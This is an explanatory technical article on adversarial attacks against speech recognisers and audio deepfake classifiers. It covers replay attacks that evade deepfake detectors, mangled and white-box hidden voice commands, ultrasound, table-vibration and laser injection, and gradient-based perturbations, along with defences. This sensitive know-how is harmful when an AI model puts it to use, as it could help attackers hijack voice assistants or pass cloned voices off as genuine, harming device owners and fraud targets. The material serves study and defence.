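# Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition and Robustness Testing of Audio Deepfake Classifiers

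## How speech recognisers and deepfake classifiers process sound

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). A deepfake classifier takes the same kind of recording and returns a score for whether the speech is genuine or synthetic. Genuine speech, which papers call bona fide, comes from a person. Synthetic speech comes mostly from text-to-speech systems, which read a text aloud in a chosen voice, and from voice conversion, which changes one speaker's recording into another speaker's voice. Recognisers and classifiers both use measurements of sound that differ from what a listener attends to, and either can fail on a recording that sounds normal or meaningless to a listener.

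A hidden voice command is a sound that a speech recogniser transcribes as a command but that people rarely understand. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues computed a sound that CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, would transcribe as "okay google, take a picture". They played it 100 times from a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx returned the command 82 times. They also paid crowd workers to transcribe commands made in the same way, and judged that only one of the 377 transcriptions had the meaning of the command.

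Playing synthetic speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can be enough to fool a deepfake classifier. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded genuine and synthetic clips using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. One classifier detected every original clip made by the speech synthesiser XTTS v2, but only 59.4% of the re-recorded versions, and labelled the rest as genuine. Its accuracy on genuine clips barely changed (98.3% before, 97.7% after). He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *ReplayFactor*, where a public classifier detected 55% of replayed Chinese speech from recent synthesisers.

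### From air to features

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, that the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency to be preserved. Speech models commonly work at 16,000 samples a second, so they receive nothing above 8,000 hertz (cycles per second).

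One sample on its own carries almost no information about speech, so the next step cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, follows the usual recipe. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, give its settings: frames of 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second a frame holds 400 samples and the next begins 160 samples later, so neighbouring frames share 240. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out what happens to each frame:

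1. A window function fades the frame's edges, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that the sound never contained.
2. The fast Fourier transform splits the frame into its component frequencies.
3. A bank of overlapping triangular filters adds up the energy in each of a set of bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which is narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like the ear's own resolution.
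4. A logarithm compresses the range between loud and quiet.

If X(f, τ) is the spectrum of frame τ and M_m is the filter for band m, the feature is

S(m, τ) = log Σ_f |X(f, τ)|² M_m(f).

The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency bands along the other. Whisper uses 80 bands and reduces each second of sound from 16,000 numbers to about 8,000. Taking the squared magnitude discards each frequency's phase (where the wave is in its cycle), and the bands are wider at high frequencies, so they blur more detail there.

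Older recognisers compress the sound further. Sphinx reduces each frame to 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and adds their rates of change to make 39 numbers. Many deepfake classifiers have used linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), a variant with evenly spaced bands that keeps more high-frequency detail.

A learned encoder replaces this recipe with filters learned in training. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) passes raw samples through seven layers of short sliding filters. These produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound, much like the frames in the hand-made recipe. A Transformer, a network that relates every time step to every other, then adds context. The training needs no transcripts. It hides about half of the time steps, and the network has to distinguish the true content of each hidden step from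 100 distractors taken from the same recording. Developers can then adapt the pretrained encoder to a particular task with far less labelled data, and they have done so for both speech recognition and deepfake detection.

### From features to text

A recogniser must turn fifty or a hundred vectors a second into a few words a second. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes how the toolkit Kaldi does this in two stages. First, a neural network estimates how probable each phonetic unit is in each frame. A decoder then searches a large graph of pronunciations, words and grammar for the most probable path. Sphinx works similarly but uses an older statistical model instead of the neural network.

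Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does not use the graph. The network assigns each time step a character or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so "c c _ a _ t t" becomes "cat". Whisper has an encoder and a decoder. The decoder generates the text piece by piece, each time using the encoder's output and the text so far. Some newer recognisers use a large language model as the decoder.

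*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), with figures up to 27 March 2026, counts the decoders of its open recognisers as 32 Transformers, 26 CTC, 12 language models and 8 transducers, with hybrids counted twice. Transducers step through the frames as CTC does but also take account of the text already written. Much of the early attack research used Sphinx or Kaldi, so its success rates don't show how often the same method would work on a current system.

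In most of these designs, the transcript depends on more than the audio. Early versions of Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many of the training transcripts named the speakers. Radford and colleagues removed this behaviour by training the models further on transcripts without those names.

### From features to a score

A deepfake classifier starts the same way as a speech recogniser but has a much simpler final stage. In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025), a pretrained encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, a pooling step condenses the sequence into one vector for the whole clip, and a small output layer turns that vector into a score. The operator chooses a threshold, and clips with scores on one side of it are labelled "synthetic". In many experiments, the clips last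 only two to four seconds.

A classifier's threshold is chosen separately from its model and can become outdated even when the model does not. In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from genuine speech alone and set its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of other genuine clips, which should flag one genuine clip in a hundred. They then tested it on data with new synthesis systems, different source recordings and lossy compression, and concluded that a threshold fixed on the old data was not a stable rule for the new data.

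The tests in this field keep returning to a handful of classifier types:

- RawNet2 works directly on samples. Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2*, adapted it from speaker recognition: about four seconds of sound pass through fixed band-pass filters, convolutional blocks and a recurrent layer that gathers the frames into one vector.
- AASIST puts a graph on top of a similar encoder. Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, represent frequency bands and moments in time as nodes and learn how much weight each pair should carry. As *SpAArSIST* (2026) explains, only the highest-scoring nodes go forward to the decision, so a few regions of a clip can settle it.
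- Detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 swap hand-designed filters for the pretrained encoder. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, attached it to AASIST and trained the two together on genuine and synthetic speech. The classifier in the replay example above, W2V2-AASIST, is of this type.
- WavLM detectors use an encoder whose pretraining, according to *WavLM* (2021), combines predicting hidden speech with removing noise. *Audio Deepfake Detection with Self-Supervised WavLM and Multi-Fusion Attentive Classifier* (2023) introduced it as a front end for deepfake detection, and Niekurzak and colleagues use it too.
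- Whisper detectors keep the recogniser's encoder and discard its decoder. Kawa, Plata and colleagues (2023), in *Improved DeepFake Detection Using Whisper Features*, reasoned that an encoder trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings would ignore most natural blemishes and so help to expose artificial ones.

### What the systems discard and what listeners use

Feature extraction for a recogniser should keep whatever distinguishes one speech sound from another and discard the rest. Schönherr and colleagues list pitch, residual noise and room acoustics among the things to discard. But people use some of this information, such as the rise and fall of a voice and its rhythm, to help them recognise a sound as speech.

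Carlini and colleagues exploited this gap to build their commands. A sound in normal speech might last a dozen frames, but Sphinx's model is fairly insensitive to duration, so they gave each sound as few frames as they could, starting from four. The features still matched the command, but the audio lost the timing that listeners need. In a follow-up test, they placed a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person. Only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe the command.

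A recogniser's features also include energy that people cannot hear because a louder sound nearby covers it. Schönherr and colleagues hid their changes there, close to the threshold of hearing.

Deepfake classifiers depend on faint traces of synthesis that most listeners would ignore, such as irregularities at high frequencies and errors in phase. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker can damage these traces. When He and colleagues played one utterance through two loudspeakers, the recordings lost high-frequency energy in different patterns, most visibly above 4,000 hertz. The words remain clear after such a loss. Müller and colleagues think replay probably removes the traces their classifiers relied on, which would explain why it changed the classification of only the synthetic clips.

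Some classifiers instead mistake genuine speech for synthetic speech. Müller and colleagues warn that if the fakes in a training set are noisier than the genuine clips, a classifier can learn to treat poor sound as a sign of synthesis, and it will then label every re-recorded clip synthetic, including recordings of real people. Sen and colleagues saw a milder form of this with background noise. Their classifiers often mistook noisy genuine speech for noisy synthetic speech, especially when the pretrained encoder had not been trained further. Testers therefore cannot assume which kind of error a degraded recording will cause.

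### Terms for attacks

An adversarial example is an input built so that a model gives a wrong output. The attacker starts with a recording x and adds a signal δ, the perturbation:

x′ = x + δ, with F(x′) ≠ F(x),

where F is the model. A hidden voice command can also start from nothing, with no original recording underneath.

A corruption is a change that nobody optimised against the model, such as noise, compression or reverberation. Motive does not affect the definition. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice into a telephone is attacking the bank, but the distortion from the loudspeaker and the room is still a corruption. Corruptions test how a system copes with conditions it might meet anyway, while adversarial examples test how it copes with someone searching for its weak points.

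An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one, F(x′) = y′. Against a speech recogniser, garbling a transcript is much easier than replacing it with a chosen sentence. Against a classifier with two labels, the two attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong label.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can calculate how a small change in any sample would alter the output. The attacker uses the same method that trains neural networks, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the recording step by step. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues tried both kinds of attack. Their black-box commands, aimed at Google's recogniser on two phones, worked in 60% of trials, compared with 85% for ordinary speech, and people understood about 41% of them.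 Their white-box attack, which used full knowledge of Sphinx, produced the one-in-377 result already mentioned. Knowledge of the model clearly helped, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the two attacks targeted different recognisers.

With file input, the model receives the attacker's file exactly as made. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. The white-box commands against Sphinx worked as files but at first failed completely over the air. To fix this, the team had to play and re-record the sound during optimisation, and one command took 32 hours to make. Schönherr and colleagues report success in up to 98% of cases against Kaldi, but they fed the audio directly into the recogniser, so that figure does not measure the risk to a smart speaker across a room.

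### Decibels and error rates

The decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two powers on a logarithmic scale, as 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂). Ten decibels means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 3 dB about double. A sound meter reading such as 88 dB is relative to a fixed reference close to the quietest sound people can hear.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. In the phone experiments the commands measured 88 dB and the background 73 dB, an SNR of 15 dB, so the speech had about 32 times the power of the noise. At an SNR of 0 dB, the speech and noise have equal power. At −5 dB, the noisiest setting that Sen and colleagues tested, the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

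Word error rate (WER) measures a transcript against a reference text:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

If the reference is "turn on airplane mode" and the recogniser writes "turn off the airplane mode", it has made one substitution and one insertion against four reference words, a WER of 50%. With enough insertions, WER can exceed 100%. The best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard averaged 5.42% on short English recordings in March 2026. Differences of style count as errors unless both texts first go through the same clean-up, which typically removes capitals, punctuation and fillers and writes numbers in one way. Radford and colleagues found that this step cut WER by up to half on some datasets, so two WERs are comparable only if the clean-up was the same.

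A false alarm is genuine speech labelled synthetic, and a miss is synthetic speech labelled genuine. In the replay example, the classifier correctly labelled 97.7% of genuine clips and 59.4% of clips synthesised by XTTS v2, so its false-alarm rate was 2.3% and its miss rate for that synthesiser was 40.6%. Papers often use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but some treat genuine speech as the class to detect, which swaps the two terms, so it helps to check which class is meant before copying a number.

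If higher scores mean "more likely synthetic", raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the classifier to miss more fakes. For example, on 100 genuine and 100 synthetic clips, a classifier might raise 12 false alarms and miss 2 fakes at a threshold of 0.3, but raise 2 false alarms and miss 13 fakes at 0.7. If it makes 6 errors of each kind at 0.5, its equal error rate (EER) is 6%. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. One limit of EER is that finding the threshold where the two error rates are equal requires labelled test data, which a deployed system lacks.

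Müller and colleagues measured the EER of six public classifiers before and after replay, and it rose for all six. W2V2-AASIST, the best of them, went from 10.6% to 24.8%, and RawNet2 went from 25.9% to 43.1%. The Whisper-based classifier was already near chance at 44.7% and rose to 49.5%.

### A room as a convolution

Noise adds a separate sound to the speech. A room adds delayed and weakened copies of the speech itself, as the sound bounces off walls and furniture. The room impulse response (RIR) is the recording that an ideal click would leave in that room: the click as it arrives directly, followed by its echoes. Because each sample of speech behaves like a small click of its own height, anyone who has the RIR can calculate how any recording would sound there. The operation is convolution:

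y[n] = Σ_k h[k] x[n − k],

where x is the dry recording, h the RIR and y the result.

For example, a two-sample recording, [1, 0.5], can be combined with a room response of [1, 0, 0.3], which represents the direct sound at full strength and one echo at 30% strength two samples later. The direct sound contributes [1, 0.5, 0, 0]. The echo contributes the recording delayed by two samples and multiplied by 0.3, or [0, 0, 0.3, 0.15]. Their sum is [1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15]. The same arithmetic applies to real responses, which run to thousands of samples, depending on the room's reverberation time.

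Loudspeakers and microphones have impulse responses, as rooms do, and the response measured from a whole recording setup combines all three. Müller and colleagues tested whether noise alone could explain their replay results by adding it to the original files at SNRs between 15 and 40 dB. Detection of XTTS v2 fell by 0.2 percentage points with added noise, compared with 40.6 points with replay. Those noise levels are fairly mild, and Sen and colleagues found that errors cluster at 5 dB and lower, so the comparison does not rule out heavy noise as a cause. It does suggest that convolution is the more likely cause in an ordinary re-recording. A measured impulse response still omits some effects of re-recording, such as the distortion of a small loudspeaker driven too hard, which convolution cannot reproduce.

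## Commands hidden in noise, ultrasound and light

Feature extraction throws away part of every recording, so many different sounds give a recogniser nearly the same features. An attacker can search among those sounds for one that people do not recognise as speech. Attackers can also use ultrasound or laser light to put an ordinary spoken command into the microphone without anyone nearby hearing it.

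### Mangling a command without knowing the recogniser

Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, attacked Google's recogniser without knowing its internal workings. (The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google".) Their program computes the MFCCs of a spoken command, then reverses the calculation to produce audio. MFCCs hold too little information to rebuild the original waveform, so the program fills the gaps with noise. The resulting audio keeps most of the MFCC features but loses much of what listeners rely on.

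Four settings control the damage: the length of a frame, the step between frames, the number of mel bands and the number of coefficients. The attacker adjusts them in a loop:

1. Mangle the command with one choice of settings.
2. Send the result to the recogniser. If the transcript is wrong, choose settings that preserve more detail and start again.
3. If the transcript is right, play the sound to people. If they understand it, choose settings that preserve less.

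The loop ends when the recogniser succeeds and people fail. The victim hears nothing of these trials, because the attacker runs them in advance.

Two members of the team each listened to about 500 candidates and picked 105 between them. They then shortened the list with the help of crowd workers. All the commands they kept worked on a Samsung Galaxy S4 lying 30 cm from the loudspeakers in a quiet room. More than 95% of workers transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. Their guesses at the mangled version included "cookie coo coo" and "People hall", and the median guess needed as many corrections as the phrase has speech sounds. Familiar words were easier to catch, and more workers made out a command to open Facebook than one to open a less popular website.

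Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack in 2016 under harder conditions. They put the loudspeakers three metres from the same model of Samsung phone and an iPhone 6, and played background recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. Each phone figure comes from 40 trials. To measure human understanding, the team judged whether each worker's transcription had the same meaning as the command.

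| Command | Version | Phones correct | Listeners correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | Normal | 90% | 89% |
| "OK Google" | Obfuscated | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Normal | 75% | 69% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Obfuscated | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | Normal | 90% | 87% |
| "Call 911" | Obfuscated | 40% | 94% |

The attack did not reduce the phones' recognition of "OK Google", and most listeners could not understand the altered command. But it made "call 911" harder for the phones to recognise and slightly easier for people to understand. The phones also stopped recognising speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the SNR fell below 5 dB.

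The team had believed that its "call 911" sound was unintelligible. It blames this mistake on priming, the effect of knowing a phrase in advance on what one hears, because the people who chose the sound already knew the phrase. That explanation is odd, since knowing a phrase normally makes it easier to hear, and the team underestimated how easily others would understand it. The team also suggests that "call 911" is so common in the United States that the American workers recognised it from very little. Under either explanation, testers should play each candidate sound to new listeners who do not know the phrase, over several rounds if necessary. An attacker can do this too, so one badly chosen sound does not show that a command is safe.

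### Building a command for CMU Sphinx

Carlini and colleagues had full knowledge of Sphinx, so they did not need the original recording. They first used gradient descent to adjust the samples in a frame step by step until its MFCCs came close to a target. The resulting commands were no better than the black-box ones, so the team changed the target.

Sphinx represents each speech sound as a short series of states. Each state covers a range of features using eight bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and features near the centre of any one of them score well. An attacker's sound therefore only has to lead Sphinx through the right states in the right order, and does not need to copy the features of a real utterance.

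If x_i holds the 13 MFCCs of frame i, Sphinx scores the 39 numbers

y_i = (x_i, x_{i+2} − x_{i−2}, (x_{i+3} − x_{i−1}) − (x_{i+1} − x_{i−3})).

The second part measures how fast the features are changing, and the third how fast that change is itself changing. For a chosen Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ in each dimension j, the attack looks for the x that minimises

Σ_i Σ_j (y_i^j − μ_i^j)² / σ_i^j.

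This is a least-squares problem, which has an exact solution. Gradient descent then finds sound samples with the required MFCCs. The program builds the command one frame at a time, trying all eight Gaussians for each frame and keeping the best. It has to work frame by frame because Sphinx keeps only the 100 most probable paths during decoding, so it would already have dropped a command that scored well only at the end.

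After the team gave the harder words a few extra frames, more than 90% of the finished phrases worked when supplied directly as audio files. Playing them through a loudspeaker was harder, because gradient descent tends to produce sharp spikes that a loudspeaker's membrane cannot follow. Penalising the spikes helped but was not enough. The team then played each frame through the loudspeaker, recorded it, compared the recorded features with the intended ones, shifted the target by the difference, and repeated the process 50 times.

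That produced the command described in the previous section, which worked in 82 of 100 plays and was almost never understood by people. Workers understood normal speech in 74% of transcriptions, so the task itself was possible. The 82 successes came in a room with almost no background noise, with the command played through the loudspeaker used to build it.

### What listeners can still make out

Listeners who fail to transcribe a command may still hear more than noise. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) made new commands with the white-box method and gave listeners an easier task than transcription, two-choice questions where guessing would score 50%. A later check confirmed that people could not transcribe such commands. Other listeners got 0.6% right after one play, compared with 97% for clear synthetic speech.

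In one of the two-choice experiments, listeners heard the same clip forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time. Assuming they guessed whenever they could not tell, they could tell in about 41% of trials. The result was similar (68.9%) with the five original clips from 2016. When asked to complete a familiar phrase with one of two words, listeners who had played the clip only once, before seeing the choices, scored 69.8%. They also solved sums such as "six minus two" 64.6% of the time, which is hard to do without catching most of the words.

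These results weaken the claim that people hear the white-box commands as meaningless noise. They are weaker evidence about whether a victim would notice an attack, because the listeners knew there might be a message and were concentrating on finding it, unlike someone cooking dinner next to a smart speaker. Whether people can transcribe a command and whether they can tell it is speech need to be tested separately.

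### Warnings, challenges and detectors

Carlini and colleagues also tested ways to stop hidden commands. The simplest is for the device to beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts one. The team calculated that cancelling a beep with an opposing sound wave would be nearly impossible, but an attacker could drown it out with a loud noise. People may also get used to the signal and ignore it, and a warning is of little use if nobody is in the room or the action cannot be undone.

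A device could instead ask the user for confirmation. A fixed spoken reply adds little protection, because the attacker can hide that too. The team considered audio CAPTCHAs, short puzzles of distorted speech that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. They ran 50 challenges from each of two services through Google's recogniser, which perfectly transcribed more than half of one set and more than two-thirds of the other. Recognisers have improved much since 2016, so this defence is probably weaker now.

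Another option is to damage the sound slightly before transcribing it. A hidden command is often only just good enough for the recogniser, so a small loss should hurt it more than normal speech. The filter discards samples at random:

- Keeping 92% of samples reduced correct transcriptions of obfuscated sentences from 41.7% to 26.6%, and cost normal speech about one percentage point.
- Keeping 80% reduced them to 7.5%, but cost normal speech about 14 points.

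The milder setting still lets through more than half of the attacks that would otherwise work. The stronger setting would annoy anyone who relies on voice control.

The best result came from a simple classifier trained to separate normal speech from black-box commands. It caught 99.8% of the commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal speech. On a separate collection of recordings of people with varied accents, it wrongly rejected 0.8%. The 99.8% covers only the type of attack it was trained on, and it caught just 69.3% of 51 white-box commands, which were not in its training data. The team expected that an attacker could design commands to evade the classifier, but none of these tests included such commands.

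### Exploiting the features that recognisers share

The white-box command was tied to one recogniser and one loudspeaker. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, looked for distortions that would work on many systems at once. They started from a property of the Fourier transform. If a short stretch of sound plays backwards, the strength of each frequency stays exactly the same and only the phases change:

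|X_reversed(f)| = |X(f)|.

Most recognisers keep the strength of each frequency and discard its phase, as the log-mel formula in the previous section does. The team cut speech into very short windows and reversed the sound within each one, which leaves a jagged waveform that sounds noisy to people. The windows do not line up with the recogniser's frames, so the features change a little, but usually not enough to spoil the transcript. The team also tried scrambling the phases directly, adding high tones that the recogniser filters out, and speeding up the speech.

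The distortions take seconds to compute and require no knowledge of the model. The team tested ten recognisers and two speaker-identification services, and seven of these twelve systems were proprietary. When given audio files directly, each recogniser correctly transcribed at least one distorted version of every phrase it was tested on. For the proprietary systems, the team needed fewer than ten queries to find such a version. The speaker-identification services still attributed the distorted speech to the original speaker, so a voice check would not necessarily stop such a command.

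The over-the-air tests were smaller. With a loudspeaker one foot (30 cm) from a microphone, Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its samples, and six other recognisers transcribed 20 of 24. Kaldi failed on every sample at first and succeeded only with less distorted ones. The phrases, such as "open the door", were two to four words long and did not include wake words.

Abdullah and colleagues relied on established research about hearing rather than testing whether people could understand the sounds. They argued that online listening tests have too many uncontrolled variables, such as the listener's age, first language and headphones. They used the attack settings to narrow thousands of candidate sounds to fewer than ten, then suggested that the attacker listen to those and pick the worst-sounding. The "Call 911" example shows why this is unreliable. Their results are good evidence that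 recognisers tolerate the distortions, but they don't show how many people would understand the commands.

The team doubted that a more robust model would help, because the features it receives are almost the same with or without the attack. A standard algorithm for separating speech from noise did not help, since it detected speech in all 36 attack files they tried. They saw more promise in checking whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker or a person, though this would sometimes reject real users.

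Current recognisers could share part of this weakness. Whisper still discards phase when it computes its spectrogram. Encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 receive the raw samples, so they could in principle learn to detect the reversed windows. These possibilities are inferred from the models' designs, and only a test on a particular recogniser would show whether the attack works.

### How ultrasound becomes speech inside a microphone

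People cannot hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and voice assistants filter them out before converting the signal to numbers. Yet in *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) controlled phones, a smart speaker and a car's navigation system with commands sent entirely in ultrasound. The attack works because the microphone and its amplifier distort the signal slightly before it reaches the filter.

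An ideal microphone would produce an output proportional to its input s. A real one adds a small squared term:

output = A·s + B·s².

The attacker takes a spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone with frequency f, much as an AM radio station does:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft).

Every part of this signal is above the range of hearing if f is high enough. Squaring it creates new frequencies, some of them low. The filter then removes everything ultrasonic and leaves

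(B/2)(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²).

The middle term is the original command. The last term is a distortion of it, which a defender can look for. For example, when a 2 kHz tone is carried at 20 kHz, the sound in the air contains only 18, 20 and 22 kHz, but the microphone's output also contains 2 kHz, the difference between neighboring frequencies. Zhang and colleagues measured this tone in both microphone types they tried.

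They then tested 16 device models running seven recognition systems. Nearly all the devices accepted the commands, at maximum distances from 2 to 175 cm. The hardware mattered more than the recogniser. Siri accepted commands from up to 175 cm on an iPhone 4s but only 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. On an iPhone 6 Plus, it responded only to the wake phrase, and only from 2 cm. Noise also limited the attack. An Apple Watch accepted "turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels, but only 30% of the time at street levels.

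Some assistants also check whose voice says the wake phrase. In 2017, before convincing voice cloning became cheap, the team trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, 35 of which activated it.

Most of these tests used laboratory equipment. A portable version built around a phone had a range of 27 cm. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported successful attacks on an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away. A later attack called LipRead reached 25 feet (7.6 metres) by spreading the signal over an array of loudspeakers, but it needed a clear line of sight.

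Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, removed the need for a line of sight by sending the ultrasound through a table. A small disc fixed underneath makes the tabletop vibrate, and the vibration travels to any phone lying on top. They chose a type of wave that moves the surface mainly up and down, because this motion passes more easily into the phone. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through three of four table materials. It reached 30 feet (9 metres) along a metal table, the longest table they could get. They also hid a microphone under the table and told the phone's assistant to lower its volume, so that they could hear its replies but the owner could not. In one demonstration, the assistant read out a passcode from a text message.

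Attackers might prefer frequencies just below 20 kHz, because ordinary loudspeakers reproduce them better. A video or a compromised device could then deliver the command without special equipment. But Zhang and colleagues pointed out that some children can hear this near-ultrasound, and that part of the signal may pass straight through the filter and corrupt the recovered speech. When some energy from their portable device leaked below 20 kHz, it sounded like crickets.

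All these ranges come from hardware made in 2020 or earlier. Most of the phones tested in 2020 were still vulnerable, three years after the weakness was published. But the range could differ by a factor of 40 between two iPhones running the same assistant, so old results are no substitute for testing a phone sold in 2026. A better recogniser would not solve the problem, because the recording it receives already contains the spoken command.

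The most direct fix is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound, which the iPhone 6 Plus suggests is feasible. For other microphones, Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit placed before the filter that would detect the modulated ultrasound, recover the command and subtract it from the recording. They also trained a classifier to spot the distortion in recovered speech. It labelled all 14 test clips correctly, but every clip was the phrase "Hey Siri" from one of two speech synthesisers, so the test was far too limited to estimate an error rate. Ning Zhang, one of the SurfingAttack team, told SciTechDaily that a soft woven cloth under the phone would block much of the vibration from attacks through a table.

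### How light becomes speech inside a microphone

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the small opening above a device's microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with the waveform of a spoken command. The microphone responded as if it had picked up the sound. According to the slides from the team's talk at the Black Hat security conference, this happens because the light produces electrical effects in the microphone's chip and makes the diaphragm move. Unlike ultrasound, this method does not depend on squaring a high-frequency tone, because the brightness already follows the speech.

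The laser controlled products using Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal at distances of up to 110 metres, including from a separate building. Many of the devices did little to check who was speaking, so the team could use one to unlock a front door with a smart lock. A later poster by the team, *Light Commands*, reports more than 17 vulnerable systems, with large differences in the optical power and distance each required. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone, so the device's position in a room matters more than the distance.

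A device with several microphones might detect a light attack by comparing their signals, because a voice reaches all of them while a narrow beam may strike only one. The Black Hat slides list this comparison as future work, along with new designs for microphones and their openings. A manufacturer could also put a barrier inside the opening to block any straight path for light, or cover the opening with an opaque material that lets sound through. *Light Commands: hacking voice assistants via laser beam* (2019) warns that an attacker could respond with a more powerful laser, to make up for the light lost or to burn through the barrier.

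## Perturbations kept below the threshold of hearing

A mangled command sounds like strange noise, which can make people suspicious. A less conspicuous attack adds a perturbation to an ordinary recording, such as speech or music, so that the recogniser transcribes the attacker's text while the original remains easy to hear. In one example from Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi transcribed a newspaper sentence about a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

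### Gradient descent through the recogniser

A five-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples, and the attacker can change all of them. To choose the changes, the attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target text. Its gradient shows how much a small change to each sample would raise or lower the loss.

Every stage of the recogniser, from the Fourier transform to the last layer of the network, is a formula with a known derivative, so a white-box attacker can find the gradient by multiplying the derivatives together from the output back to the waveform. Each step then moves all the samples a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

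δ ← δ − η ∇_δ L(F(x + δ), y′),

where y′ is the target transcript, L the loss and η the size of the step. An attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of such steps.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, changed a whole recording at once, whereas the white-box attack on Sphinx built its sound one frame at a time. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that uses CTC. They also tried a single large step along the gradient, which works on image classifiers. This could cause errors in the transcript but could not produce a chosen sentence, because the loss dropped at first and then levelled off well short of the target.

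Optimised noise causes far more recognition errors than random noise of the same power. When Olivier and Raj (2022) added white noise to speech at an SNR of 0 dB in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, the largest Whisper model had a WER of 32.6%. An untargeted perturbation at 35 dB, with about a three-thousandth of the speech's power, produced a WER of 45.3%. A recogniser that copes well with background noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

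### The loss for a target transcript

Fifty times a second, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each letter, the space and the blank. Many sequences of letters and blanks collapse to the same text, and any of them would serve the attacker. CTC adds up their probabilities:

Pr(y′ | x) = Σ_π Π_i p_i(π_i),

where π runs over every sequence that collapses to y′, and p_i is the network's output at time step i. The loss is −log Pr(y′ | x), the same quantity that developers minimise when they train the network.

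Suppose the target is "ab" and there are three time steps. Five sequences collapse to it: "aab", "abb", "_ab", "a_b" and "ab_". If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "b" 0.4 and the blank 0.1 at every step, the five sequences have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. These add up to 0.24, so the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.43. Changing the sound so that "a" becomes more likely at the first step and "b" at the last would reduce the loss.

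Carlini and Wagner combined this loss with a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L_CTC(x + δ, y′), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

The constant c sets how much the target text matters compared with a small perturbation. The limit τ applies to the perturbation's peak, relative to the peak of the recording:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max|δ_i| / max|x_i|).

The attack starts with a high limit on the perturbation's loudness. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit and searches again, until it can't find a quieter one that works.

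The team tried 100 recordings with ten wrong transcripts each, and counted a success only if DeepSpeech returned the target exactly. All the attacks succeeded when DeepSpeech received the files directly. The average distortion was −31 dB. The formula uses 20 rather than 10 because it compares amplitudes instead of powers, so the amplitude ratio is

10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028, or about 1 to 35.

If the loudest sample in a recording had a value of 10,000, the perturbation would peak at about 280. Results varied widely, with 95% between −15 dB (an amplitude ratio of about 1 to 6) and −45 dB (1 to 178). The abstract describes the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original. That figure probably comes from squaring the amplitude ratio, which gives a power ratio of about 0.08%, and it does not measure what people hear.

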